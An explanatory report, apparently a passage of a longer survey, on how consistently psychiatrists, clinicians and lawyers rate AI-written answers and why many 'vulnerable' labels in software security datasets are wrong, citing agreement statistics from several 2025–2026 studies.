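Developers can resolve some of this disagreement by adding the missing details to their test cases, but the effect will probably be small. The uncertainty categories explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and prompts with missing context may differ in other ways that also divide physicians.

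### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote prompts about conditions ranging from ADHD to psychosis, at three levels of severity and three levels of directness. In the least direct version of a prompt about drinking, the user says their after-work routine has become more elaborate, while in the most direct, they say they are drinking far more than before. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts.

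After practising together for 90 minutes, the three psychiatrists worked alone, scoring all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities without knowing which model had written each answer. The ICC for a single rater was lowest for boundaries and ethical disclaimers (0.087) and highest for active listening (0.295). It was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs to between 0.223 and 0.556, which is still only poor to fair reliability.

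The team compared types of risk using the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between each psychiatrist's score and the mean of all three scores. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give a deviation of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67.

| What a bad answer might do | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|
| Reinforce hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Support suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Support self-harm without suicidal intent | 0.566 |
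| Go along with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforce hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Encourage avoidance | 0.492 |
| Support continued substance use | 0.482 |
| Reinforce obsessive behaviour | 0.475 |
| Reinforce a distorted body image | 0.469 |
| Punish ADHD behaviour | 0.461 |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that psychiatrists disagreed most on the most safety-critical items, but their data only partly support this. Answers about suicide and self-harm made up a fifth of the total but seven of the ten that divided the psychiatrists most. However, the team's table shows slightly more disagreement about hallucinations than about suicidal thoughts, and eating disorders and addiction, which also kill people, rank near the bottom.

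Disagreement did not rise steadily with clinical severity either. The deviation was highest for high-severity prompts (0.552), but it was lower for moderate ones (0.497) than for mild ones (0.512).

The gap between suicide and ADHD is also small, at 0.137 points on a five-point scale. It was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but ten types of risk make 45 possible pairs, and a result like this is easy to find by chance among that many comparisons. The deviation covers all eight qualities, including empathy and active listening, so the psychiatrists could disagree a lot about an answer to a suicidal person while agreeing about whether it was dangerous.

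### What the psychiatrists said

After the scoring, the team interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A looked first for harm and generally passed an answer that avoided it. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the answer would lead someone to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive a person away. Psychiatrist C wanted answers to account for the user's culture and be open about the limits of AI.

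These differences were clearest in the scores for boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 96% of the answers that A gave a 4. C explained that an answer had to explicitly remind the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional, to earn a high score. A gave high scores to answers that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues see this as a disagreement about values that more training couldn't resolve. The interviews partly support this view, since A and C gave coherent reasons for opposite standards. But the rubric added to the disagreement. A score of 2 meant the answer had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 meant it stated the AI's role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. An answer that sensibly recommends a doctor but has no disclaimer fits half of each description.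 Separate questions about the disclaimer and the referral would probably have reduced the disagreement, though A and C would still have differed on how much a missing disclaimer matters.

The team also misinterpreted the harm scores. The psychiatrists had a rubric on screen that defined a 5 as no foreseeable harm. C gave the highest average scores for severity (4.73) and likelihood (4.78), and the team took this to mean C saw the most danger. By that definition, C saw the least, and B, with averages of 3.94 and 3.96, saw the most. C was therefore lenient about harm, though strict about disclaimers and empathy.

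All three psychiatrists also gave average harm scores of around 4 or higher, where 4 means minor omissions very unlikely to hurt anyone. The study mostly measured whether psychiatrists could rank nearly harmless answers by harm. It has much less evidence on whether they would agree about plainly dangerous answers.

### A study in which clinicians agreed

Spring Health, a mental healthcare company, makes VERA-MH, an automated safety test for chatbots. One AI model plays a user who may be suicidal, the chatbot responds, and another model grades the conversation. To check the grades, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 2026) had six clinicians employed by Spring Health rate 90 of these conversations. Two were psychologists, two were counsellors and two were family therapists. One psychologist and two of the other four clinicians rated each conversation.

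The clinicians used a 30-item form to judge whether the chatbot detected a possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of AI. The items covered specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. The worst behaviour the clinicians found determined the rating, which could be "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" or "high potential for harm". A fourth option, "not relevant", was for conversations with no sign of risk.

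All three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases (74.7%). They split two to one in 113 cases and three ways in one. Clinicians differed in 229 of 1,350 pairwise comparisons, or 17%. Given how often they used each category, random ratings would have differed 72% of the time, so alpha was 0.77 (1 − 0.17/0.72, calculated from unrounded figures). Some of the agreement was automatic, because a "not relevant" rating on the first question carried over to the other four, but removing those ratings barely changed the result.

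The clinicians' most common disagreement, in 63 of the 229 pairs, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The worst behaviour sets the rating, so one disputed item on the form can move a conversation from the best category to the worst. Clinicians disagreed most about whether the chatbot had properly guided the user to human care, which is arguably the most important question when someone is in danger.

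### Why the two studies differ

| | Psychiatrists' study | VERA-MH validation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 360 single answers | 90 conversations |
| Ratings | eight qualities, scored 1 to 5 | five questions, four categories, 30-item form |
| Preparation | one 90-minute session | training, calibration and feedback between batches |
| Identical ratings between two clinicians | 34% | 83% |
| Alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 |

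The choice of statistic can greatly change how strong agreement looks. *MedTutor* (2026) reports an alpha of −0.228 for three radiologists who rated AI-written teaching material, although their scores were within one point of each other 94% of the time. A lenient measure, such as whether at least two of three clinicians agree, makes agreement look stronger. By that measure, clinicians agreed on 612 of 658 judgements (93%) in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots talk to simulated teenagers, and the VERA-MH clinicians agreed in 449 of 450 cases.

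But the choice of statistic doesn't explain why the psychiatrists agreed less than the Spring Health clinicians. Both teams reported alpha, and the share of identical ratings differs just as much, at 34% for the psychiatrists and 83% for the Spring Health clinicians. The psychiatrists had five options instead of four, which makes a match less likely, but not nearly enough to account for the gap.

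The range of quality among the answers is a more plausible explanation for low agreement. If real differences between answers have a variance of 1.5 and raters' disagreements have a variance of 0.5, the ICC is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or 0.75. If the answers are nearly all alike, with a variance of only 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.17, even though the raters disagree no more than before. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026), agreement on one item was near zero because the experts found almost every response acceptable.

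The VERA-MH conversations varied widely, with 31% of ratings in the best category and 24% in the worst. The psychiatrists' harm scores were bunched near the top of the scale, which probably lowered the ICC for harm. But bunching should also have made identical scores more common, and they were rare across the eight qualities combined. Both teams have released their ratings, so anyone can check how often the psychiatrists gave identical scores for harm alone.

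Questions about specific, observable things seem to produce more agreement than general scales. The clinicians who built *MedConsultBench* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.84 when identifying red flags, the warning signs of a serious condition, and 0.81 when sorting diagnoses by severity. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), agreement was among the highest for red flags and history taking, but poor for whether the doctor or AI explained things clearly.

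General quality scores can also be unreliable when nobody is in crisis. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six clinicians rated the quality of advice for people who monitor their blood sugar. The single-rater ICC was 0.154 for the chatbot's answers and 0.045 for answers written by clinicians. Both are lower than the psychiatrists' overall figure of 0.269.

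A yes-or-no format does not by itself make physicians agree. HealthBench's criteria have only two options, and physicians' agreement on them still has an alpha of about 0.37. Three AI models classed roughly 70% of the criteria as value judgements rather than matters of fact or procedure, and physicians disagreed somewhat more about criteria with more value-judgement language. But the wording explained only about 1% of the disagreement, so rewriting the criteria might not help much either.

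The best evidence on how preparation affects clinicians' agreement comes from an earlier version of VERA-MH. For the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations after little training, using a rubric whose categories were hard to tell apart. Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 57% of the time. Overall, the clinicians rated 46% of the behaviour as best practice and 7% as actively damaging. Together, these figures imply an alpha between about 0 and 0.15, compared with 0.77 in the later validation study.

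Both rounds covered the same topic and so had the same stakes, which is strong evidence that clinicians can disagree badly about suicide risk for reasons researchers can fix. It isn't clear which fix worked, because the team changed the rubric, the form, the training, the clinicians and the conversations together. Feedback between batches doesn't seem to have raised agreement, since alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations and 0.77 after all 90, although agreement might have dropped further without it.

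The later clinicians shared an employer, and nobody can yet say how much that helped them agree. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that common procedures and attitudes to risk may have inflated agreement. One way to test this would be to give the same form and training to clinicians from elsewhere, ideally including psychiatrists whose views differ as much as those of A and C.

The VERA-MH rubric also settles in advance some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists. For example, it classes a chatbot's failure to mention that it is an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. A clinician who considers this a serious failure can still apply the rule and give the same rating as the others. High agreement therefore shows that clinicians can follow the rubric, which is useful for consistent testing, but it is weak evidence that they share its priorities.

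Finally, the VERA-MH clinicians read conversations of up to 20 turns, while the psychiatrists saw one message and one answer. Psychiatrist B described how hard it was to imagine who would receive the answer: "I might imagine a different person than you do." Missing context also divided physicians in HealthBench. Longer conversations may have reduced the problem, but neither study varied the amount of context, so the size of any effect is unknown.

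### Does danger itself matter?

None of these studies varied the level of danger while keeping everything else the same. The comparisons they allow suggest that any effect on clinicians' agreement is small or inconsistent in direction.

For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers about severe mental illness, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI gives only this range, so agreement on suicide and on emotional reliance could have differed by at most six points. It is harder to judge whether the agreement was good, because kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, depends on how many answers the experts found undesirable. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they found half of the answers undesirable, but between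 0.09 and 0.28 if they found only a fifth undesirable.

In the VERA-MH study, the AI grader matched the clinicians' ratings better on conversations with users at imminent risk than on those with users at lower risk. This is indirect evidence that clinicians agree more when the danger is greater, since the team didn't break down the clinicians' agreement with each other by risk level, and each group was small. The grader also did better when users spoke openly about suicide, so the more dangerous conversations may just have been easier to judge.

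The quality of AI answers can strongly affect how often clinicians agree, even when the danger is constant. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, had two critical care clinicians score two AI triage tools on the same 40 emergency cases. The clinicians gave identical scores 68% of the time for the better tool, which averaged 5.75 out of 6, and 49% of the time for the other, which averaged 4.63. Scores near the top of a scale have less room to differ, but this 19-point gap in agreement is still much larger than the 3.3-point gap between emergency referrals and the HealthBench average.

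The stakes do cause trouble when clinicians decide how serious a case is. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked three physicians to rate each of 4,249 possible clinical actions on a nine-point scale. They report 95.5% concordance, but they count any three ratings within a three-point range as concordant. On this scale, failing to take an action rated 7 does mild harm, 8 moderate harm and 9 severe harm, so three physicians who each chose a different one of these ratings would still count as agreeing.

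Wu and colleagues recognise that ratings of severe harm are noisy, so they count harm as severe only when all three physicians do, and otherwise lower it by one level. This protects AI systems from a single harsh rater, but it also lets one lenient physician remove a case from the severe category. The concordance figure also comes from unusually favourable conditions. Specialists had already added missing details or adjusted the recommendations in 61% of cases, and the team kept only cases that every reviewing specialist approved.

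Disagreement between clinicians about seriousness can change how many cases a test counts as dangerous. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians labelled the same 94 messages to a mental health chatbot. The first labelled 18 as crises, and the second labelled 26. The team used the labels of the first clinician, who was more experienced, as the answer key, so the test would not have penalized a safety filter for missing messages that only the second clinician labelled as crises.

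More agreement wouldn't necessarily make these judgements correct. A meta-analysis cited by Jafari and colleagues found that clinicians predict suicide risk only marginally better than chance, even with real patients. As Psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." VERA-MH's users are simulated, so Bentley and colleagues also cannot yet tell whether the chatbots that clinicians rate as safer keep more people safe.

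## How reliably can lawyers judge AI legal work?

Researchers could in principle check the clinicians' judgements by following the patients. Legal cases have outcomes too, but winning or losing is weak evidence of how good the legal work was. Most studies of how well lawyers judge AI therefore measure whether the lawyers agree with each other. They agree closely when they can check an answer against an authoritative source, and much less when they have to decide how good it is.

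### Why winning a case proves little

Court decisions are a poor test of whether lawyers can judge the quality of legal work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary judgment brief, which argues whether a court should decide a case without a trial. A strong brief can fail because the facts are bad or the judge has other preferences, and a weak one can succeed because the law clearly favours that side. If researchers showed lawyers two opposing briefs and used the court's decision as the answer key, lawyers who could spot the stronger case would score well even if they could not tell good drafting from bad. Lawyers who correctly preferred the losing brief would be marked wrong. A contract clause that nobody ever disputes has no court decision to use as a key.

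Legal work can also be good in some ways and bad in others. A memo can be thorough but unclear, or it can be precise but give no advice. Two lawyers can agree on a memo's strengths and weaknesses and still disagree about whether it is better than another memo.

Researchers usually ask lawyers either to score an answer with a rubric, as physicians did for HealthBench, or to compare answers. Unlike a comparison, a rubric records why an answer won or lost points. But comparing answers lets lawyers consider qualities they recognise but find hard to write down, such as persuasiveness. Yang and colleagues tested both methods on the same tasks with the same group of lawyers.

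### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty tasks

The team took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private test set owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Former lawyers at large American firms wrote the tasks, 14 of which concern litigation and 16 business transactions. In one, the model has to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and in another it drafts questions for a court to put to prospective jurors. Legal experts had also written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

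To find out which method worked better, the team needed answers whose quality ranking it already knew. It told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The model wrote 50 answers to each task at each level.

The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Eleven worked at two large firms and 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. Each lawyer alternated between the two methods from task to task. For a rubric task, they scored three answers, one from each level. For a comparison task, they chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparative judgements.

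| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements matching the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 if the lawyers' pooled judgements put a task's three levels in the intended order, 0.5 if they swap two neighbouring levels, and −1 if they reverse the order. Random orders average 0, so the rubrics did only slightly better than chance.

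The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 is much wider than the gap between individual judgements because pooling magnifies small differences in accuracy. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If 17 lawyers each pick the intended winner 66.9% of the time and err independently, their majority picks it 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only 64% of the time. In the study, pooled comparisons put the better level ahead in 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the pair, and pooled rubric scores did so in 53% to 60%. For a developer who can afford only one lawyer per answer, the relevant figure is 66.9%, meaning that about one comparison in three went against the intended order.

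### Better answers or longer ones?

In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-level answer was also longer. The lawyers could therefore have done well by preferring the longer answer, which would also help explain why they were so quick.

Yang and colleagues tested this by having 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The team kept each "excellent" answer the same but had the model regenerate the weaker one, making it longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter. The lawyers preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% of the time afterwards.

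The team's model splits the excellent answer's advantage into a part that goes with length (L) and a part that does not (Q), in percentage points:

before = 50 + Q + L

after = 50 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage is associated with length. If length were balanced, lawyers would pick the excellent answer 57.0% of the time, a little above the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they cover different pairs and length may also have helped answers earn rubric points.

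Lawyers are sometimes right to prefer the longer answer. A legal memo may be longer because it covers an exception or a risk that the shorter one left out, and the regenerated answers may have gained substance as well as words. In the original data, lawyers also chose the higher level about as often when the gap in length was smallest (64.0% of the time) as when it was largest (65.7%).

If the extra words add nothing, though, a shared preference for them is a systematic error. When each lawyer picks the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, a majority vote of 17 lawyers picks it only about 30% of the time. The rank correlation may therefore be high partly because the shared preference happened to favour the intended winner.

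### Was the intended order correct?

The "true" ranking in JudgmentBench reflects only the level of quality each answer was meant to have, and an answer meant to be excellent is not necessarily better than one meant to be good. A transactional lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences between levels realistic, but GPT-5.4 preferred the "excellent" answer to the "good" one in only 69 of 100 pairs, and the "good" answer to the "intermediate" one in 67. The team chose not to make the levels easier to tell apart, so that the comparisons would not be trivial. Some of the lawyers' apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct judgements about answers that did not turn out as intended.

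The results by experience make this a serious possibility:

| Years of experience | Comparisons matching the intended order | Rubric scores matching it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 55.7% | 50.6% |

The most experienced lawyers matched the intended order least often, and not much more often than chance, though the figure is uncertain because there were only seven of them. Perhaps they cared less about length, or valued things that the six dimensions left out. They may also just have been less careful. But if seniority is a sign of good judgement, their results are a reason to doubt the intended order as a standard.

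Claude Opus 4.8, used as a judge, picked the intended winner in 89.0% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. This result is also hard to interpret, because the model may be a better judge of legal writing, or it may be better at recognising what a closely related model writes when told to be excellent.

The study does not show whether lawyers judge complex tasks less reliably. Yang and colleagues chose tasks that varied in perceived complexity, but they reported results only by practice area, experience and time spent. Lawyers' comparisons were about equally accurate for litigation (67.3%) and transactions (66.5%). Rubrics were somewhat more accurate for litigation (57.0%) than for transactions (51.8%). The team has released the individual judgements, so other researchers could compare simple tasks with complex ones.

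### Why the rubrics did so badly

Most of the rubrics' criteria did not distinguish between the levels. On a single criterion, answers from two different levels earned the same number of points about 75% of the time. The higher-level answer earned more points in 13% to 14% of comparisons and fewer in 11% to 12%. Such small differences are easy to miss in a total score. Removing the penalties for errors and irrelevant material changed the lawyers' results little.

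In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of 84 criteria concerned one of the six dimensions, mostly completeness. But a completeness criterion typically tests only whether the answer mentions a particular point, and a capable model may mention it at every level. The difference between good and excellent work may then be how well the answer analyses the point, for which the rubric gives no credit.

Rubrics written to distinguish between these particular answers might have done better. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried something like this in *LexRubric*, using 872 questions about Chinese law. They had strong and weak models answer each question, then looked for rubrics that failed to separate the models or ranked the weak one higher. Legal experts approved repairs to those rubrics, and the team dropped questions that still separated the models poorly. This makes a rubric more sensitive, but it builds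 in the assumption that the strong model's answer is better.

### When lawyers have something to check against

Lawyers agree far more when they compare an answer with a court's ruling. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) built the LEGIT dataset from about 24,000 Korean civil and administrative judgments. A model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claim, then has to predict the court's order and give reasons. To mark those reasons, the team used another model to turn each judgment into a tree of issues, where each branch records what a party argued and what the judge decided. In one case, a family claims on a life insurance policy. The insurer has to pay if the death was an accident, which depends on whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external.

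Seven licensed lawyers, split into two groups that could not communicate with each other, marked answers to 44 problems covering 300 issues. For each issue, they recorded whether the answer raised it and whether the answer reached the same conclusion as the judge. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.87, above the usual standard of 0.8.

Several features of the test made agreement easier. The team kept only cases in which the law determines the outcome and removed those that typically depend on a judge's discretion, such as claims for damages or disputes about shares of negligence. Lawyers would probably disagree most about the removed cases. Alpha also measures agreement on the total score, and half of the points depend on whether the predicted order matches the court's, which is close to a clerical check.

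The 44 problems included 15 easy, 15 medium and 14 hard ones, classed by how many issues the court had to decide. Lee and colleagues report that models scored lower on harder cases, but they give only an overall figure for the lawyers' agreement, so it is unknown whether the lawyers agreed less on the hard problems. Even if they agreed just as much, that would show only that answers are as easy to check against a complex ruling as against a simple one, because the judge had already done the difficult part.

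Reviewers may not need to be specialists if they have a good enough reference. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of its authors marked a model's answers to questions about statutes and reached a kappa of 0.88. They had the official answer and the relevant documents, which, according to the paper, made reliable marking feasible without specialised legal expertise.

Agreement is lower when reviewers have to apply the law themselves. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) studied compliance with the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. They used a model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems, many of which broke a rule. Three reviewers from a group of six law students, graduates and qualified lawyers rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

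Alpha was 0.651, just under the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two people, one strict by 0.92 points and the other lenient by 0.60. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. In HealthBench, by contrast, differences in strictness explained very little of the disagreement. A constant bias is among the easier errors to fix because researchers can estimate and subtract it without discarding anyone's work.

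Reviewers disagreed on some excerpts for other reasons. Three reviewers gave the risk management of one credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5. On average, reviewers disagreed most on the articles on data governance and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Marino and colleagues asked the reviewers to flag any excerpt that was difficult to judge, which could have shown whether they agreed less on harder excerpts. The reviewers rarely flagged any, and the team suspects they struggled to tell which were hard.

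Results from other legal studies are less clear. Three legally trained annotators reached an alpha of 0.615 on 500 queries in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026). In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but kappa was only 0.14 because the step was almost always present. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave most of the model's summaries the same high marks. Neither of these last two studies shows whether lawyers would agree on work of mixed quality. Many studies of legal language use a single annotator or do not report agreement, according to *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025).

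### Judging an answer point by point

Lawyers can also check an answer one statement at a time. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), from the contract-review company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work. The lawyers said they usually break it into separate assertions and check each one. The team built a tool that does the splitting for them, a small-scale version of task decomposition.

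Suppose the question is what a contract says about payment. A model splits the answer into "Legal Data Points", such as the statement that an invoice is due within 45 days. The reviewer marks each point as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds anything important that is missing, for example that the supplier can suspend its services if the customer pays late. The tool then calculates two scores:

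correctness = correct points / (correct points + incorrect points)

relevance = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of correct points among all correct or irrelevant points, and R is the share of correct points among all correct or missing points.

Two legal experts reviewed answers to 150 questions about contracts, both with the tool and by scoring whole answers from 1 to 5. Their agreement on correctness was 0.77 without the tool and 0.88 with it, a gain of 11 percentage points that the team reports as 11%. Agreement on relevance barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. The figures for each type of contract imply that these are the shares of answers that both experts scored the same. Their scores matched on correctness for 115 answers without the tool and 132 with it, and on relevance for 80 and 81.

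These shares are not corrected for chance. The team says more than 90% of the answers were typically fully correct, so chance alone could produce about 81% agreement on correctness. Agreement may have improved and still be modest. The reviewers also worked from the same list of points, which removes one source of disagreement but could lead both to overlook the same thing.

Splitting the answer probably helped reviewers judge correctness because they could check each statement against the contract. But relevance depends on what the client needs, which reviewers can't determine from the contract.

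This does not necessarily contradict JudgmentBench, where lawyers did badly when they scored answers criterion by criterion, because the two studies measured different things. Enguehard and colleagues measured agreement between reviewers and had no independent check on whether the agreed scores were right. Yang and colleagues came closer to testing validity, which is whether a method measures what it is supposed to, although they had to use a constructed order.

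In their data, agreement between lawyers was a poor guide to the validity of their pooled judgments. Where more than one lawyer scored the same answer with a rubric, reliability was 0.442, which the team calls moderate, but the pooled scores hardly followed the intended order, so the lawyers were apparently agreeing on something else. When lawyers compared answers instead, two lawyers favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, yet their pooled choices recovered the order well. Two independent lawyers who are each right 66.9% of the time should match 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²), which is very close to the observed rate. Most departures from the intended order therefore look like random error, which pooling removes. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers, so they might have agreed more on identical pairs.

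The studies also compared their methods with different alternatives. LeMAJ's reviewers did better judging an answer point by point than giving it a single mark, but they never compared two answers. The lawyers in JudgmentBench never gave a single overall mark. Neither study rules out using point-by-point checks for some purposes and comparisons for others. Checking each statement makes sense for finding out whether an answer misstates a contract. Several lawyers' comparisons are probably more informative than a rubric for deciding which of two briefs is better, provided that the briefs are of similar length.

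### The price of expert labels

Yang and colleagues estimate that their lawyers' time, about 242 hours, was worth $48,500. They did not spend that amount, because the law firms contributed their lawyers' time for free. The estimate uses a rate of $1,000 an hour for the firms' lawyers and $125 for Snorkel AI's lawyers. These rates imply that the firms' lawyers supplied only about 21 of the hours but more than 40% of the value. A comparison of median length costs about $32 at the higher rate and $4 at the lower one, and a rubric score costs $79 or $10.

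Earlier projects needed far more reading. In *CUAD*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) described a dataset of more than 13,000 annotations marking the contract passages a lawyer should review. They valued it at over $2 million, or roughly $150 per annotation, because people had reviewed each of its 9,283 pages at least four times. The estimate assumes $500 an hour, although law students with 70 to 100 hours of training did some of the work. The organisation behind CUAD later produced MAUD, which has more than 47,000 labels on 152 merger agreements, according to the legal research site beSpacific.

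| Project | What the experts did | Estimated value or cost | Approximate average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | marked passages in contracts | over $2 million | $150 per annotation |
| Chen and colleagues | wrote model answers and rubrics | $154,000 | $177 per question |
| Yang and colleagues | scored or compared answers | $48,500 | $16 per judgement |
| Lee and colleagues | checked answers against rulings | $2,400 | $4 per issue |

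The prices in the table do not fall steadily, because the tasks differ so much. Checking an issue against a ruling takes a minute or two, while writing a rubric requires an expert to work out what a good answer should contain. Chen and colleagues paid three experts between $44 and $74 each per question to write rubrics, but only about $1.50 per expert per question to apply them to six models' answers. A rubric can therefore be worth its cost if developers reuse it many times. JudgmentBench also underestimates the time that comparisons save on new tasks, because it leaves out the time spent writing rubrics.

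The right experts are not always available, even when there is money to pay them. Marino and colleagues found very few people who knew the EU AI Act well and were willing and able to do long annotation work, so they accepted people with more general legal training. The Act had entered into force only in August 2024, and no court had yet interpreted it, so even a specialist would have had no rulings to check an answer against.

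## Why are so many labels in software security data wrong?

Audits of the datasets that researchers use to train and test AI vulnerability detectors found that a large share of the "vulnerable" labels were wrong. Vulnerabilities are flaws that an attacker could exploit, and labels for them should be easier to check than most expert labels. A programmer who suspects a flaw can often run the program and see whether an attack works, whereas a lawyer applying a new statute may have no ruling to check an answer against. Most of the errors came from a shortcut in collecting the labels, and only a minority look like mistakes an expert would make.

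### Labels taken from patches

Deciding whether a function (a named block of code that does one job) is safe takes a specialist. Dataset builders avoid this work by using the history of open-source projects. When a developer fixes a security flaw, the project stores the changes as a "commit". Public databases often link that commit to a CVE, an entry in the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Builders collect these commits, take the code as it was just before each fix, and apply the label "vulnerable" to every function the commit changed. According to *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026), this shortcut replaced expert judgement with data engineering and made much larger datasets possible.

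Suppose a function `copy_name` copies a user's name into a 64-byte space without checking that it fits. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. To fix this, the developer makes `copy_name` take the size of the space as a second input. Three other functions call `copy_name`, so the developer has to edit them to supply the size. The developer also corrects a comment in a fifth function.

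| Function | What the developer changed | Dataset label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `copy_name` | added a length check | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| three callers | added the size to the call | vulnerable | not vulnerable |
| `print_help` | corrected a comment | vulnerable | not vulnerable |

Four of the five labels are wrong, although the developer made no mistake and the database had no errors. If a patch changes n functions and only one is at fault, the share of wrong labels is (n − 1)/n, so complicated fixes produce a larger share of wrong labels than simple ones. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) found in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* that correct labels typically came from simple, focused fixes.

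### Two audits by hand

Croft and colleagues drew 70 random "vulnerable" labels from each of four datasets and compared the code with the patch or warning that each label was based on.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, took 100 functions labeled "vulnerable" from each of three datasets, and two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing them. Of the labels they checked, 20% were wrong in Devign, 46% in BigVul and 71% in D2A.

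| Dataset | Source of the "vulnerable" labels | Correct, Croft and colleagues | Correct, Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | fixes linked from a CVE database | 54% | 39% |
| Devign | commits found by keyword, then filtered by hand | 80% | 47% |
| DiverseVul | security fixes | not checked | 65% |
| D2A | tool warnings that disappeared after a fix | 29% | not checked |
| Juliet | artificial programs with deliberate flaws | 100% | not checked |

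Of the 146 wrong labels that Risse and colleagues found, 71 belonged to functions that developers had edited only to accommodate the real fix, like the three callers above. Another 34 came from unrelated edits, such as new comments, and 41 came from commits that had not fixed a vulnerability.

The two teams' results for Devign differ partly because they used different standards. Croft and colleagues counted borderline cases as vulnerable, including some functions that only call a vulnerable one, while Risse and colleagues counted only the function at the source of the flaw. Risse's team also suggests that Croft's audit included "safe" labels, but Croft's team reports checking only "vulnerable" ones.

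Juliet has a perfect score because its creators inserted each flaw themselves and so knew where it was. However, Nong and colleagues cite evidence that artificial flaws are easier to detect than real ones.

Datasets for repairing code also contain wrong labels. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) examined one built from BigVul and a similar collection. They checked test samples of the ten most dangerous types of weakness and found that 56% had incorrect labels. The dataset also contained many duplicates. A repair model's accuracy fell from a reported 44% to 9% when they removed the test samples from its training data.

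### Rerunning old vulnerabilities

A working attack is much better evidence than a label inferred from a patch, but it is expensive to produce. Nong and colleagues cite one benchmark whose builders examined 448 CVEs and ended up with 23 working exploits. In October 2026, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, reported using an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, to do this work for all 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. For each label, the agent follows four main steps:

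1. **Rebuild the old version.** The agent recovers the code from just before the fix, along with the compilers and libraries it needs.
2. **Trigger the fault.** It studies the patch, chooses a tool that can detect the suspected fault, and tries inputs, adjusting them according to which parts of the code run.
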